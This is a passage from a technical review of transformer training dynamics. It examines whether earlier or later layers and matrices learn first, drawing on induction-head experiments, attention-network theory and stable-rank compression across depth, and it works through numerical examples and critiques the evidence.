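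The delay also depends on the initial weights and learning rates. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (2023) reports that the value matrix grew and levelled off before the query and key matrices moved, but only for certain initial weights and learning rates. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) varied the learning rates in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, and found that faster query and key learning concentrated attention on the informative tokens, with similar predictive performance. In one version of their model, training the output and value matrices brought the loss close to zero even with attention to the informative tokens fixed at 20%, which left little loss for sharper attention to reduce. This solution works for their fixed-length sequences, but not for Han and Ghoshdastidar's words of unlimited length.

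### Order within a layer and order across layers

An order among the parts of a layer does not imply an order among layers. Suppose the matrices of a two-layer transformer settle at these steps:

| Matrices | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 200 |
| Query and key | 500 | 600 |

The value matrix settles first within each layer. Layer 1 settles before layer 2, so the order across layers is bottom-up. Swapping the two columns would make it top-down without changing the order within either layer. Comparing layer 2's value matrix with layer 1's query matrix would be misleading, because layer 2 would seem to learn first even though each matrix in layer 1 settles before the same kind of matrix in layer 2.

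Chen and Luo also trained a two-layer transformer on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The outer matrices of both layers condensed during the same early phase, and the query and key matrices of both layers changed later. The value matrix of layer 1 therefore changed before the query and key matrices of layer 2, even though layer 2 is closer to the loss. Billa cites the paper in connection with the top-down pattern across depth, which this result supports only weakly. The initial weights were unusually small, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. The common rule of one over the square root of the model's width would give 0.125.

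Comparing the same matrices at different depths is more informative. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's query, key and value weights during training and their final values. The first layer's weights settled earlier than those of later layers under both training schedules it compared. Comparing weights avoids the changes inherited from earlier layers that make late layers look unsettled. The opposite order can also occur. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) analyzes induction heads and finds that the second layer's key matrix learns before the first layer's.

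## Two-layer transformers: when the second layer learns first and when the order reverses

The clearest evidence that a later layer can learn before an earlier one comes from induction heads. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text, so after "a b … a" it predicts b. This lets a model use an association that appears only in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. An induction head needs two attention layers, so it is a natural test of which layer learns first.

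### How an induction head works

Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. The model should predict "Lovelace", even if that name never occurred in its training data. It does so in two steps:

1. In the first layer, each token attends to the token before it and copies information about it. The vector at "Lovelace" then includes a record that "Ada" came just before. Researchers call a head that does this a previous-token head.
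2. In the second layer, the query from the latest "Ada" matches the record at "Lovelace". The head attends to that position and copies "Lovelace" into the prediction.

A single attention layer can't do this, because at first nothing in the vector at "Lovelace" connects it to "Ada". In most of the experiments on induction heads, the second layer learns before the first, even though it uses the record that the first layer makes.

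### The bigram task and the simplified model

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti and colleagues created artificial text from 65 characters. Most characters follow one another as often as they do in a sample of Shakespeare, but a few "trigger" characters in each sequence always have the same successor, which can change from one sequence to the next. For example, "s" might follow every "t" in one sequence and "k" might in another. A model can store the ordinary frequencies in its weights, but to predict what follows a trigger, it has to find what followed that trigger earlier in the sequence. No model could do this at a trigger's first occurrence, so accuracy is measured from the second.

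An ordinary two-layer transformer got over 99% of these predictions right when every sequence had the same trigger characters, and 95% when the triggers varied too. A one-layer transformer got about 55% right.

To see what each matrix had learned, Bietti and colleagues then simplified the two-layer model. It has one head per layer, vectors of 128 numbers and no normalisation. They froze the embeddings, the position vectors, the unembedding matrix, both value matrices and the first layer's output matrix at random values. They also fixed the query matrices so that they have no effect, which leaves each key matrix to determine where its head attends. Three attention matrices remain to be trained:

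- **The first layer's key matrix** has to match each position with the position before it.
- **The second layer's key matrix** has to match the current character with the record of that character at another position.
- **The second layer's output matrix** has to turn the copied character into a prediction of that character.

A linear feed-forward block after the second attention layer can store the ordinary frequencies.

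### Weight matrices as associative memories

Each of the three matrices has to link certain input vectors to certain output vectors, and a matrix can store such links as a sum:

W = Σᵢ vᵢuᵢᵀ

where uᵢ is an input vector and vᵢ the output vector that belongs with it. Multiplying W by u₁ gives Σᵢ vᵢ(uᵢᵀu₁). If the input vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, uᵢᵀu₁ is 1 for i = 1 and close to 0 otherwise, so the result is close to v₁. Random vectors come close to meeting this condition. With 128 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 0.09. Gradient descent also tends to produce matrices of this form, because the gradient is itself a weighted sum of such products.

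The recall probe tests whether a matrix W has stored the right links between inputs and outputs. For each input vector uᵢ, it computes the score vⱼᵀWuᵢ for every possible output j. Recall is the share of inputs for which the correct output has the highest score. If the second layer's output matrix scores the correct character highest for 52 of the 65 characters, its recall is 0.8.

Unlike a linear probe, the recall probe needs no training. Changes in earlier layers don't affect it either, because in the simplified model the recall of one matrix depends only on that matrix and on frozen vectors. But researchers have to know the solution in advance, so the probe would miss a matrix that had learned to perform the same function in another way.

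### Freezing matrices until iteration 300

To test which matrices depend on which, Bietti and colleagues froze different combinations of them until iteration 300. For this experiment, they removed the feed-forward block and trained the model only to predict what follows a trigger.

While the second layer's output matrix was frozen, neither key matrix learned anything. The one-layer model has the same dependence, since its attention receives no gradient until the output weights differ. The output matrix learned the correct links while both key matrices were still random, but the model's accuracy stayed poor.

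The output matrix can learn this early because random key matrices make attention nearly uniform, so the second layer passes on roughly the average of all the characters so far. The correct answer is always among them, while any other character is there only by chance. Across many sequences whose answer is "s", the average therefore contains slightly more "s" than usual. This is enough for the output matrix to link "s" in the average to "s" in the prediction, but not to identify the answer in a particular sequence.

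Between the two key matrices, the second layer's was easier to learn while the first layer's was frozen than the other way round.

The result for the output matrix depends on which other parameters are frozen. When the embeddings, value matrices and unembedding matrix are fixed at random values, only the second layer's output matrix can learn to turn a copied character into a prediction. In an ordinary transformer, the value or unembedding matrix could do part of this. The experiment therefore shows that something on the output side has to learn before attention can, but in a full model it may not be the output matrix.

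### Learning the circuit in three gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues also proved that three gradient steps, one for each matrix, can build the induction head in the order the freezing experiment suggests.

The first step trains the second layer's output matrix while attention is uniform. After this step, the model's predictions are still close to random.

The second step trains the second layer's key matrix. This works even though the first layer has learned nothing, because its uniform attention gives each position the average of all the characters up to and including that position. Suppose the trigger is the 4th character of a sequence, its successor is the 5th, and the trigger returns as the 10th. The trigger's share of the average is zero at positions 1 to 3 and 1/5 at position 5, and its mean share over all ten positions is 0.12. Position 5, which holds the correct answer, therefore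 contains more of the trigger than the average position does, and the gradient step increases the attention from a trigger to positions that contain some of it. The resulting attention is still inaccurate, because position 4 contains even more of the trigger (1/4) and every position after 5 also contains some.

The third step trains the first layer's key matrix. The second layer now attends to any position with a trace of the trigger, so a stronger trace at the position right after the trigger would improve the prediction. The gradient therefore strengthens attention from each position to the one before it, which creates the previous-token head.

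The proof relies on many simplifications. Each step uses the exact average gradient over all possible sequences. There is one trigger, all characters are equally likely, and only the prediction at the trigger's second occurrence counts towards the loss. The model has no feed-forward block, and its queries, keys and values are given different parts of the residual stream. In the last step, a linear approximation replaces the second layer's softmax.

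The proof also needs a large vocabulary, because its error bound for the second step is small only if the number of characters is much larger than the square of the sequence length. The experiments had 65 characters and sequences of length 256, whose square is 65,536. Bietti and colleagues describe part of this bound as crude, so the real requirement may be much weaker. Still, the experiments are far outside the range that the proof covers, so their agreement with it is encouraging but not conclusive. The theorem also shows only that this order works, not that other orders fail or that a model follows this order when all its matrices train at once.

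*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) has a similar result for sequences from Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before it and the model has to estimate the probabilities from the context. In a simplified model, one gradient step aligns the second layer, and then the first layer learns the correct relative position in another step, on harder examples.

### Early positions before late ones

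In the freezing experiment, the first layer's key matrix learned to look one step back much faster at the first 64 positions than at later ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest that this is because a trigger usually first appears early in the sequence, so most of the gradient comes from early positions.

The three-step theorem predicts the same pattern. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, point out that in the theorem's formula, the strength of the link from position t to position t − 1 is proportional to the probability that the first trigger occurs at position t − 1, and roughly proportional to 1/t. The 1/t factor alone makes the link at position 200 about a tenth as strong as the link at position 20.

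Wang and Sato found that the problem disappears if the model encodes relative positions, such as "one step back", instead of numbering each position. The matrix then has to learn only one link that works everywhere in the sequence. Their proof shows that how long the first layer takes to learn can depend on how the model encodes position, as well as on the layer's depth. But they train the matrices in the same order as Bietti and colleagues, so the proof is not separate evidence that this order occurs naturally.

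### What happens when all the matrices train together

Bietti and colleagues found that it helped to train the two key matrices together rather than separately, possibly because of a feedback loop in which a better record from the first layer makes matching easier for the second, and better matching gives the first layer a clearer gradient. The second layer may therefore start learning first and still be learning when the first layer starts.

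When every part of the simplified model was trained, including the feed-forward block, the model usually learned the ordinary character frequencies before it learned the induction head. The recall of the second layer's output matrix improved quickly at first, but the predictions after triggers improved only slightly until the key matrices caught up. Although the output matrix learned first, it was not the first to settle. Later in training, its recall fell slightly, apparently because the feed-forward block had begun to use the same information.

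The gap between the stages also depends on the data. Fewer or rarer triggers seemed to slow learning in the output matrix, while triggers that varied between sequences seemed to slow learning in the key matrices. The recall curves looked similar in a more realistic model with pre-norm layer normalisation, a nonlinear feed-forward block and no frozen weights.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, have a proof that doesn't impose an order. Their model sees a list of items with labels and has to give the label of one of the items again. If all the weights start at zero and each step uses the average over all possible data, the whole of training can be described with 19 numbers, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of them ended up large:

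- γ, the strength with which the output weights copy the label that the second layer found
- β, the strength with which the second layer attends to the label of the matching item
- α, the strength with which each label attends to the item before it in the first layer.

When only these three could change, the induction head formed in almost the same way, but slightly sooner. For this reduced model, Muşat and colleagues proved that the three always emerge in the order γ, β, α, so the output weights come first and the first layer's attention last. They also proved that the total learning time grows with the square of the context length.

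A rough version of the equations explains the order. Near zero, γ can grow by itself, β grows at a rate proportional to γ, and α grows at a rate proportional to βγ. If all the constants are 1, then γ = t, β = t²/2 and α = t⁴/8. At t = 0.2, γ is 0.2, β is 0.02 and α is only 0.0002. The layer nearest the input learns slowest because its gradient is multiplied by both β and γ, which are still small. This argument depends on starting from zero, because if β and γ started out large, α would receive a strong gradient immediately.

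Learning is less orderly in models with more heads. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, found that when several induction circuits could solve the same task, the initial weights determined which one emerged, and a small change in those weights could change the outcome. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) examined a language model with two induction heads in its second layer. By a measure of each head's complexity, one developed several thousand steps after the other, so a single time for when the second layer learned would be misleading in such a model.

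An induction head has more parts than the three matrices that Bietti and colleagues trained. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the circuit into five operations. The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it. The second layer reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream, matches the query to the key, and copies the result to the output. These operations form three interacting groups, which together produce the sudden drop in loss when the induction head appears. In Bietti and colleagues' simplified model, frozen random matrices in the first layer already do the copying, so the results can't show when a full model would learn that operation.

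### Two attention layers in theory and on real questions

Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, studied layer order in a different kind of attention network. If the columns of xₗ₋₁ are the token vectors that enter layer l, the layer produces

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ (cI + softmax(xₗ₋₁ᵀwₗᵀwₗxₗ₋₁ / D))

where D is the length of a token's vector. The matrix wₗ serves as both query and key, and there is no value matrix. The term cI is a skip connection, which carries the layer's input past the attention as a residual stream does. The last layer is different, because its attention weights are themselves the network's output.

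In the theory, a network with random target weights labels random inputs, and a learner with the same design tries to recover those weights. The learner uses approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly refines its estimate of the weights. Troiani and colleagues also trained the two-layer network with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and then trained a separate two-layer model on a real task. The last layer led in every case except the real task:

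| Network and method | What increases | Learned first | Learned next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, message passing | Number of examples | Layer 2, from about 0.14D examples | Layer 1, from about 0.79D examples |
| Two layers, message passing | Iterations | Layer 2, within the first few | Layer 1, starting after about 10 |
| Two layers, gradient descent | Training time | Layer 2, starting after one pass through the data | Layer 1, once layer 2 was almost correct |
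| Three layers, message passing | Number of examples | Layer 3 | Layers 1 and 2, at about the same point |
| Two layers, real questions, AdamW | Training time | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |

The rows on the number of examples show how much data a layer needs, not when it learns. With D = 1,000, for instance, an algorithm given 500 examples could learn something about layer 2 but nothing about layer 1, however long it ran. The other rows compare learning over time. In the three-layer network, only the last layer is ahead, so even there the order is not fully top-down.

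In this theory, learning the first layer also depends on the second. When Troiani and colleagues fixed the second-layer estimate at different levels of accuracy, the algorithm learned the first layer only if that estimate was almost perfect.

The real task was TREC, a collection of about 5,500 questions that a model sorts into six types, such as questions about a person or a number. The model had two attention layers, followed by averaging of the token vectors and a linear readout. The first layer reached its final weights before the second, consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that shallower layers converge faster.

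Troiani and colleagues also measured learning differently in the two experiments. On the artificial data they compared each layer with the correct weights, while on TREC, where the correct weights are unknown, they compared it with its weights at the end of training. This probably doesn't explain the reversal. Gradient descent eventually recovered both layers on the artificial data, so their final weights should be close to the correct ones, and either comparison should show layer 2 learning first.

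A more likely explanation is the skip connection. Troiani and colleagues' formula for the TREC model has no skip connection, and its attention parameters start very close to zero, so attention is almost uniform at first. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and 3. Uniform attention in the first layer turns both into 2. The second layer then outputs 2 wherever it attends, so its attention parameters don't affect the loss and receive no gradient. With a skip connection of strength 1, the two tokens would become 3 and 5. The second layer would then output 3.2 with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 4.8 with the weights reversed. Since its output would depend on where it attends, it could start learning immediately.

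Troiani and colleagues did not test this and leave the cause of the reversal open. The two experiments also differ in their data, optimiser and number of tokens. Retraining the TREC model with skip connections would be a simple check. If the second layer then learned first, the architecture would be enough to explain the reversal, without attributing it to real language.

The tasks also differ in their readout: the last attention layer produces the output in the artificial task, but a separate linear layer does on TREC. Troiani and colleagues plot only the attention layers for TREC, so the readout may have learned before both attention layers. In that case, the full order would be readout, layer 1, layer 2.

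### Readout first, then the hidden layers from the bottom

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, argues for exactly this kind of order in feed-forward networks, which have no attention. The simplest case has one hidden layer, with weights W, and a readout V. The hidden features are F = σ(XW), where σ is a nonlinear function, and the predictions are FV. If Y contains the correct answers, the gradient signal that reaches the features is

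G = (Y − FV)Vᵀ

leaving aside a correction for the means. While V is small and random, G is mostly noise. But V can start learning from random features, and after a short time t it is approximately tFᵀY. The error is still close to Y, so

G ≈ tYYᵀF

The matrix YYᵀ has a 1 wherever two examples have the same answer and a 0 elsewhere. The signal therefore pushes each example's features towards those of the other examples with the same answer, which helps the model learn the task. The hidden layer gets this signal only because the readout learned first.

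As the readout fits the training examples, the error shrinks, and so does the signal that trains the hidden layer. Weight decay leaves a small error, so the hidden layer can keep learning. Tian tested this on addition modulo 71, training on 40% of the possible pairs. The readout's weights changed most at first, and the hidden weights later. The network grokked (generalised long after fitting the training pairs) with weight decay but not without it.

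Two further experiments changed the readout directly. In the first, starting the readout at zero removed the initial noise from G, and the hidden layer learned its features sooner. In deeper networks with residual connections, the speedup was as much as tenfold. In the second, Tian replaced the trained readout at every step with the best possible one for the current features. The networks then grokked faster for three of the four moduli and more slowly for the smallest. These results support the claim that the readout's state affects when the hidden layer learns, which the order of the weight changes alone could not establish.

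Tian argues that in a network with several hidden layers, the readout again learns first from random features. Its gradient signal then passes down through the hidden layers. Their still-random weights distort the signal but leave part of it intact, so even the lowest layer receives useful information about the answers. The lowest layer is also the only one with meaningful input, because it receives the data directly while the layers above it receive random features. It is therefore the first hidden layer to learn, which gives the second layer meaningful input, and so on upwards.

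The first part of this argument is more convincing than the second. The readout learns from random features well enough to fit the training examples, so random features shouldn't prevent a hidden layer from learning either. A middle layer might learn more slowly from them, but the argument doesn't show that it has to wait. In Tian's experiments with deeper networks, the lowest layer still learns wave-like features suited to modular addition, but the experiments don't show when each of the layers above it learned.

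If Tian is right, the same training run can be described as both top-down and bottom-up. Suppose the readout fits the training examples by step 100, and three hidden layers learn useful features at steps 500, 700 and 900, starting from the lowest. The order is top-down in that the readout learns before the hidden layers, but bottom-up among the hidden layers themselves. The readout's weights might also be the last to settle, because they must adapt whenever the features below them change. Its outputs could still settle early, as the top layers did in the image classifiers of Raghu and colleagues.

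Tian's hidden layers learn in the opposite order from induction heads, where the second layer's attention learns before the first's. The difference may again come from what an untrained layer passes on. In Tian's main argument, an upper layer receives only random features from the layer below. In the induction-head models, the second layer also receives the original tokens through the residual stream, and the first layer's uniform attention adds a weak but usable record of earlier tokens. The second layer can therefore start learning before the first has learned anything.

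## Weight matrices and vision transformers: other depth patterns of compression

Billa and Kang both measured the residual stream and found the strongest compression near the output. Other studies found different depth patterns. In language models, the weights of early layers compress before those of late layers, and in one image model the late layers use more directions than the early ones. Most of these results are compatible, because a layer's weights, the vectors it produces and its influence on the output are different things.

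### Why weights and representations can differ in rank

Multiplying a representation by a matrix can't increase its ordinary rank, so even a full-rank weight matrix produces a low-rank output if its input is low-rank. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) shows that the nonlinear parts of a transformer can increase the rank.

The stable rank of the embedded text is already low before training. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) proves that with random embeddings, it is at most about 1/p, where p is the most common token's share of the text. If that token makes up 5% of the text, the stable rank is at most about 20, however wide the model is. The stable rank stays low in the blocks that follow, even though their weights are random.

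The rank of the output also depends on whether the strongest directions of the weights and the input line up. *Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations* (2026) derives an approximate formula for the keys in a one-layer transformer. If Z is the input representation, SR is stable rank, d is the width and φ is the cosine between the strongest directions of Z and W_K, then

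SR(keys) ≈ 1 + (SR(W_K) − 1)(SR(Z) − 1) / ((d − 1)φ²)

Suppose d is 501, SR(W_K) is 101 and SR(Z) is 21. If φ rises from 0.7 to 1, the stable rank of the keys falls from 9.2 to 5, even though the stable ranks of the weights and the input stay the same. In the paper's 12-layer model, however, the stable ranks of the weights and the representations both fell sharply early in training and then stayed low.

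Compressing the attention weights can raise the effective rank of the representations. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) kept only an eighth of the singular values in the attention matrices. Effective rank rose from 17.45 to 39.94 at the last layer of an untrained model, but fell from 4.21 to 3.55 at layer 8 of a trained GPT-2. According to the paper, the cut weakens what attention adds and spreads attention over more tokens. Attention in an untrained model mostly blends tokens together, so weakening it keeps them distinct. A trained model needs selective attention to keep tokens distinct, and the cut makes attention less selective.

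So a study of weights can't by itself confirm or refute Billa's result about representations, though it can show whether the weights have their own depth pattern.

### Compression of weights travels from early to late layers

Liu (2026), in *The Spectral Lifecycle of Transformer Training*, computed the singular values of every weight matrix every 25 steps in language models of 30 million to 285 million parameters. Stable rank compressed in a wave that moved from the early layers to the late ones. This created a large difference between early and late layers early in training, but the difference later reversed, leaving the late layers more compressed.

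Some invented stable ranks show how one run can produce both patterns:

| Step | Early layer | Late layer | More compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 200 | 40 | 90 | Early layer |
| 1,000 | 35 | 35 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 35 | 20 | Late layer |

A researcher who looked only at the checkpoint from step 200 would conclude that compression is strongest near the input, but the last checkpoint alone would support the opposite conclusion.

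Liu's final state agrees with Diehl Martinez and colleagues, who found that effective rank tended to fall in the later layers' weights in small Pythia models. Billa describes a collapse that "propagates top-down". If that description were extended to weights, Liu's result would contradict it, because Liu's wave moves in the other direction.

Liu's result doesn't contradict Billa's measurements, which show the lowest RankMe in the last layer's representation during roughly the first thousand steps. This is perhaps the same stage at which Liu's early layers have the more compressed weights. If the early layers' weights compress first and those layers write strongly in a few directions of the residual stream, the stream carries their output to the last layer, whose representation can then be low-rank before its own weights have compressed much.

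Liu also described the overall shape of each matrix's spectrum by fitting a power-law exponent, α. Unlike the wave in stable rank, the depth pattern in α was permanent, so a matrix can keep a distinctive spectral shape after the differences in stable rank disappear. In deeper models α was highest at intermediate depths, and the peak moved towards earlier layers as depth increased. The spread in α between layers grew with the number of layers L as L^0.26, so doubling the depth widens it by about 20%.

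Liu tested the patterns on nine models from three families, including GPT-2 and Pythia, with 8 to 36 layers and up to a billion parameters. α predicted each layer's importance, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.84. Using spectra to choose which layers to remove worked 1.1 to 3.6 times better than removing the last few. These pruning results show that α is useful for finding layers that a trained model can spare. Liu also takes them as confirmation that spectral structure has a causal role, but something else could affect both a layer's importance and its spectrum. The results also don't show that a layer with a particular α learned earlier.

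### Why other studies of weights miss the wave

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) followed the four types of attention matrix in a 12-layer model for 30,000 steps and found no depth pattern in their rank. It measured rank as the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares. That number fell from about 590 to between 550 and 575, uniformly across layers and matrix types.

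The choice of measure could explain the difference from Liu. Suppose a matrix has 600 singular values of 1, and the largest grows to 5 while the rest stay the same. The stable rank falls from 600 to 25, but the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the total stays at 594. A wave that consisted mainly of growth in each matrix's largest singular value would therefore sharply reduce the stable rank without showing up in the 99% count.

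The same example helps reconcile continued compression in late layers with a second result that seems to leave little room for it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 124 million to 2 billion parameters and used cosine similarity to compare each matrix's singular values during training with their final values. The similarity approached 1 early, at around step 1,000 in GPT-2 Small, while the weights themselves were still far from their final values. But the overall shape of a spectrum can look settled while its largest value is still changing. In the example above, the cosine similarity between the two sets of singular values is 0.99, even though the stable rank fell by 96%.

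Part of this early settling may also happen because the weights grow. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified one-layer model, that late enough in training, each step can change the relative singular values by at most an amount proportional to η/‖W‖, the learning rate divided by the size of the matrix. A spectrum can therefore stop changing because the steps have become small relative to the weights, even if the layer has not finished learning.

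The scale of the initial weights can also change how a layer compresses during training, even when the architecture's depth stays the same. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the matrix. Raising γ from the standard 0.5 to 1 makes the initial weights about 45 times smaller when d = 2,048. With γ = 0.5, the stable rank of the first layer's query matrix and feed-forward output matrix started high and declined slowly, meaning the matrices compressed gradually. With γ = 1, it dropped steeply and then climbed, meaning they compressed and then expanded.

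Initial differences between layers can also persist through training. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gave the matrices of a 24-layer model different scales at different depths, and 90,000 training steps only partly erased this pattern. A depth pattern in a trained model's weights is therefore weak evidence about learning unless one also knows how the weights were initialized.

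### Query and key matrices versus value and output matrices

Liu's wave came entirely from the query and key matrices, while the value and output matrices compressed by similar amounts at every depth. So the depth pattern concerns where attention gets information from, rather than what information it passes on. Averaging all of a layer's matrices together would dilute the wave.

Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, found that the same two groups differ in timing. They trained language models without feed-forward blocks to see what those blocks contribute. Their main attention-only model has 20 layers and 24 million parameters, and its loss in clean runs was within 0.3% of that of a standard four-layer model with the same number of parameters. They also trained other sizes, for up to 105 billion tokens, and tracked the stable rank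 of the weight matrices.

In every model, the stable rank of the query and key matrices stopped changing within the first quarter of training. The stable rank of the matrix that writes content to the residual stream kept rising until the learning rate began to fall near the end. This was the second feed-forward matrix in standard models and the attention output matrix in attention-only models, which have no feed-forward blocks.

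Two differences may explain the apparent conflict with Liu's finding that output matrices compress. Liu's validation models include GPT-2 and Pythia, which have feed-forward blocks, and in such models Ndubuaku and colleagues saw the continuing gain in the feed-forward matrix instead. The two results also cover different periods. The longest runs took about 100,000 steps, so checkpoints a quarter of training apart were 25,000 steps apart and would miss a wave that passed within a few thousand.

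The stable rank figures are averages over layers, so they don't show how stable rank varies with depth. A change like Liu's reversal could be lost in the average. If an early layer's query matrix rose from a stable rank of 40 to 45 while a late layer's fell from 40 to 35, the average would stay at 40.

Ndubuaku and colleagues found that the stable rank of the query and key matrices stops changing. They conclude that the model learns where to attend early and then stops changing it, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Rotating a matrix changes which tokens attend to which without changing its singular values or stable rank, and Zhang and colleagues found that weights keep changing after their spectra have settled. Comparing each query matrix throughout training with its final version would show whether it had stopped changing.

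For the same reason, the result doesn't conflict with the one-layer models in which output weights started learning before attention. The difference in stable rank concerns which weights stop changing first, and value and output weights could start learning first and still be the last to stop.

Some of the growth in rank may come from the training method. According to *Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints*, the largest singular value of the attention output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix grows rapidly early in training, and the Muon optimiser suppresses this growth. Ndubuaku and colleagues used Muon for much of their work and found that it left the spectra of query and output matrices two to three times flatter than AdamW did. They also started the output matrices at a reduced scale, which for a 20-layer model is about a sixth of the usual one, so the later gain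 in rank may partly be the climb that Hang and colleagues saw when they started with small weights.

*Q-First* (2026) provides further evidence that the two groups of matrices diverge with longer training, though it compares two separate models rather than two points in one run. In a publicly released model, the value matrices had about three times the stable rank of the query and key matrices. In a model with the same architecture but only 372 million tokens of training, all three had a stable rank close to 56. The released model's query and key matrices were not far below that, at about 48, so most of the gap seems to come from a higher rank in the value matrices.

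A model may still depend on nearly all the directions in a weight matrix with a low stable rank, even the most compressed one in the network. The query and key matrices in the released model are 1,024 wide, and 918 directions are needed to hold 99% of the sum of squared singular values. Cutting them to rank 48 raised the loss by 1.92 bits per byte of text, and cutting them only to rank 512 still raised it by 0.15. Cutting the value matrices to rank 48 raised it by 4.62. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports a similar result for models that had learned an algorithm. Keeping 50 directions in the main weight matrices preserved about 88% of the squared size of the learned changes, but accuracy stayed at chance.

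### A vision transformer whose rank rises with depth

Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-I*, report the clearest exception to the compression of representations in late layers. They trained ViT-Small/16, a 12-layer vision transformer, to sort photographs into 100 classes. A vision transformer divides each image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It also adds a token called CLS, which gathers information from the patches, and predicts the class from that token's final vector.

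After each of 100 passes through the training images, they computed effective rank from the token vectors of the same 1,000 validation images. Effective rank rose over training in nearly all layers and reached higher values in the deeper ones. It rose most in the final CLS vector, which is closest to the loss. The patch and position embeddings changed little.

This study and Billa's both measured representations, so their results conflict if late-layer compression is taken to be a general property of transformers, but what each study observed is compatible with the other. Billa's collapse was over by about step 1,000, and one pass through the images takes several hundred steps at common batch sizes, so an early collapse in the image model could have begun and ended between the first few measurements. The low rank that remained in Billa's last layer at the end of training is harder to reconcile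 with the image model, since both studies measured that stage.

The tasks may explain that difference. Billa's last layer often has to distinguish only a handful of possible characters, while the image model has to distinguish 100 classes. If a layer represented each class with its own vector, with all the vectors equally far apart, they would span 99 directions after subtracting the mean. The last layer's rank should then depend on the number of possible outputs. Training the same vision transformer on two classes and on 100 would test this.

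The two calculations also differ because Kapil and Upla subtract the mean vector and Billa does not, which can make Billa's figures lower. The image study examines one model and includes no intervention. Kapil and Upla report the rise in rank as an observation and do not settle its cause.

A second measurement on the same kind of model gives another depth profile. *TGO-II* (Kapil and Upla, 2026) estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which one can move locally while staying among the data. It compared each CLS vector's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the second nearest, r₂. For points spread evenly in D dimensions, the average of log(r₂/r₁) is 1/D, so ratios closer to 1 imply more dimensions.

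Layer 8 had the highest intrinsic dimension at the end of training and layer 12 one of the lowest. A layer can have both a high effective rank and a low intrinsic dimension. For example, points along a curve that winds through ten dimensions can have an effective rank of nearly 10, but their intrinsic dimension is 1. The last layer might similarly spread the images over many directions overall, while neighbouring images differ in only a few. However, the two profiles are not strictly comparable, because the effective ranks for the 12 layers came from all the tokens and the intrinsic dimensions only from CLS.

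Other studies suggest that the pattern depends on the model and how it is trained. Liu, Paquette and Sous, in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, found that the spectrum of a transformer's activations falls off more steeply in later layers, so the activations are concentrated in fewer directions near the output. *Spectral Lens* (2026) found that the sequence of collapse, expansion and compression reported in *Tracing the Representation Geometry* varied with batch size and model design. In the 20-layer attention-only model of Ndubuaku and colleagues, every layer's representation had an effective rank of at least 173 out of 512, compared with about 2 in Billa's modular arithmetic experiments.

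### Small input changes narrow most in early layers

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked how many independent changes to the input can still affect the final vector. They used Jacobians. If h is the vector that enters layer l and h′ is the vector that leaves it, the layer's Jacobian Jₗ is the matrix with entries

∂h′ᵢ / ∂hⱼ

so a very small change δ in the input changes the output by Jₗδ. By the chain rule, the effect of a change at layer l on the output of the last layer, L, is the product of all the Jacobians in between:

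Pₗ = J_L … Jₗ₊₁ Jₗ

The effective rank of this product, computed here from its squared singular values, is roughly the number of directions in which a small change still has a noticeable effect at the end.

Such a chain can narrow even if no single layer removes a direction. Suppose each layer doubles changes in one direction and leaves changes in two others the same size. One layer then has an effective rank of 2.4. If three layers in a row double the same direction, changes in that direction grow eightfold and the chain's effective rank is 1.2. If each layer doubled a different direction, changes in all three would grow equally and the effective rank would be 3.

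In Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the full chain of 32 layers. In Gemma 4 E4B, it was 5.9 for the full chain of 42 layers. Training reduced the effective rank of OLMo 3 7B's full chain roughly eightfold, from about 326 before training to about 42 after 1.41 million steps. The calculation kept at most 512 directions for the Llama products and for OLMo's full chain, so 436 and 326 may be underestimates.

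The narrowing was steepest in the early layers. Fernando and Guitchounts link this to the spectral radius, the size of a Jacobian's largest eigenvalue, which tends to be large in those layers. But the evidence for that link is weak, since the correlation between effective rank and spectral radius across Llama's layers was only −0.33 (p = 0.06).

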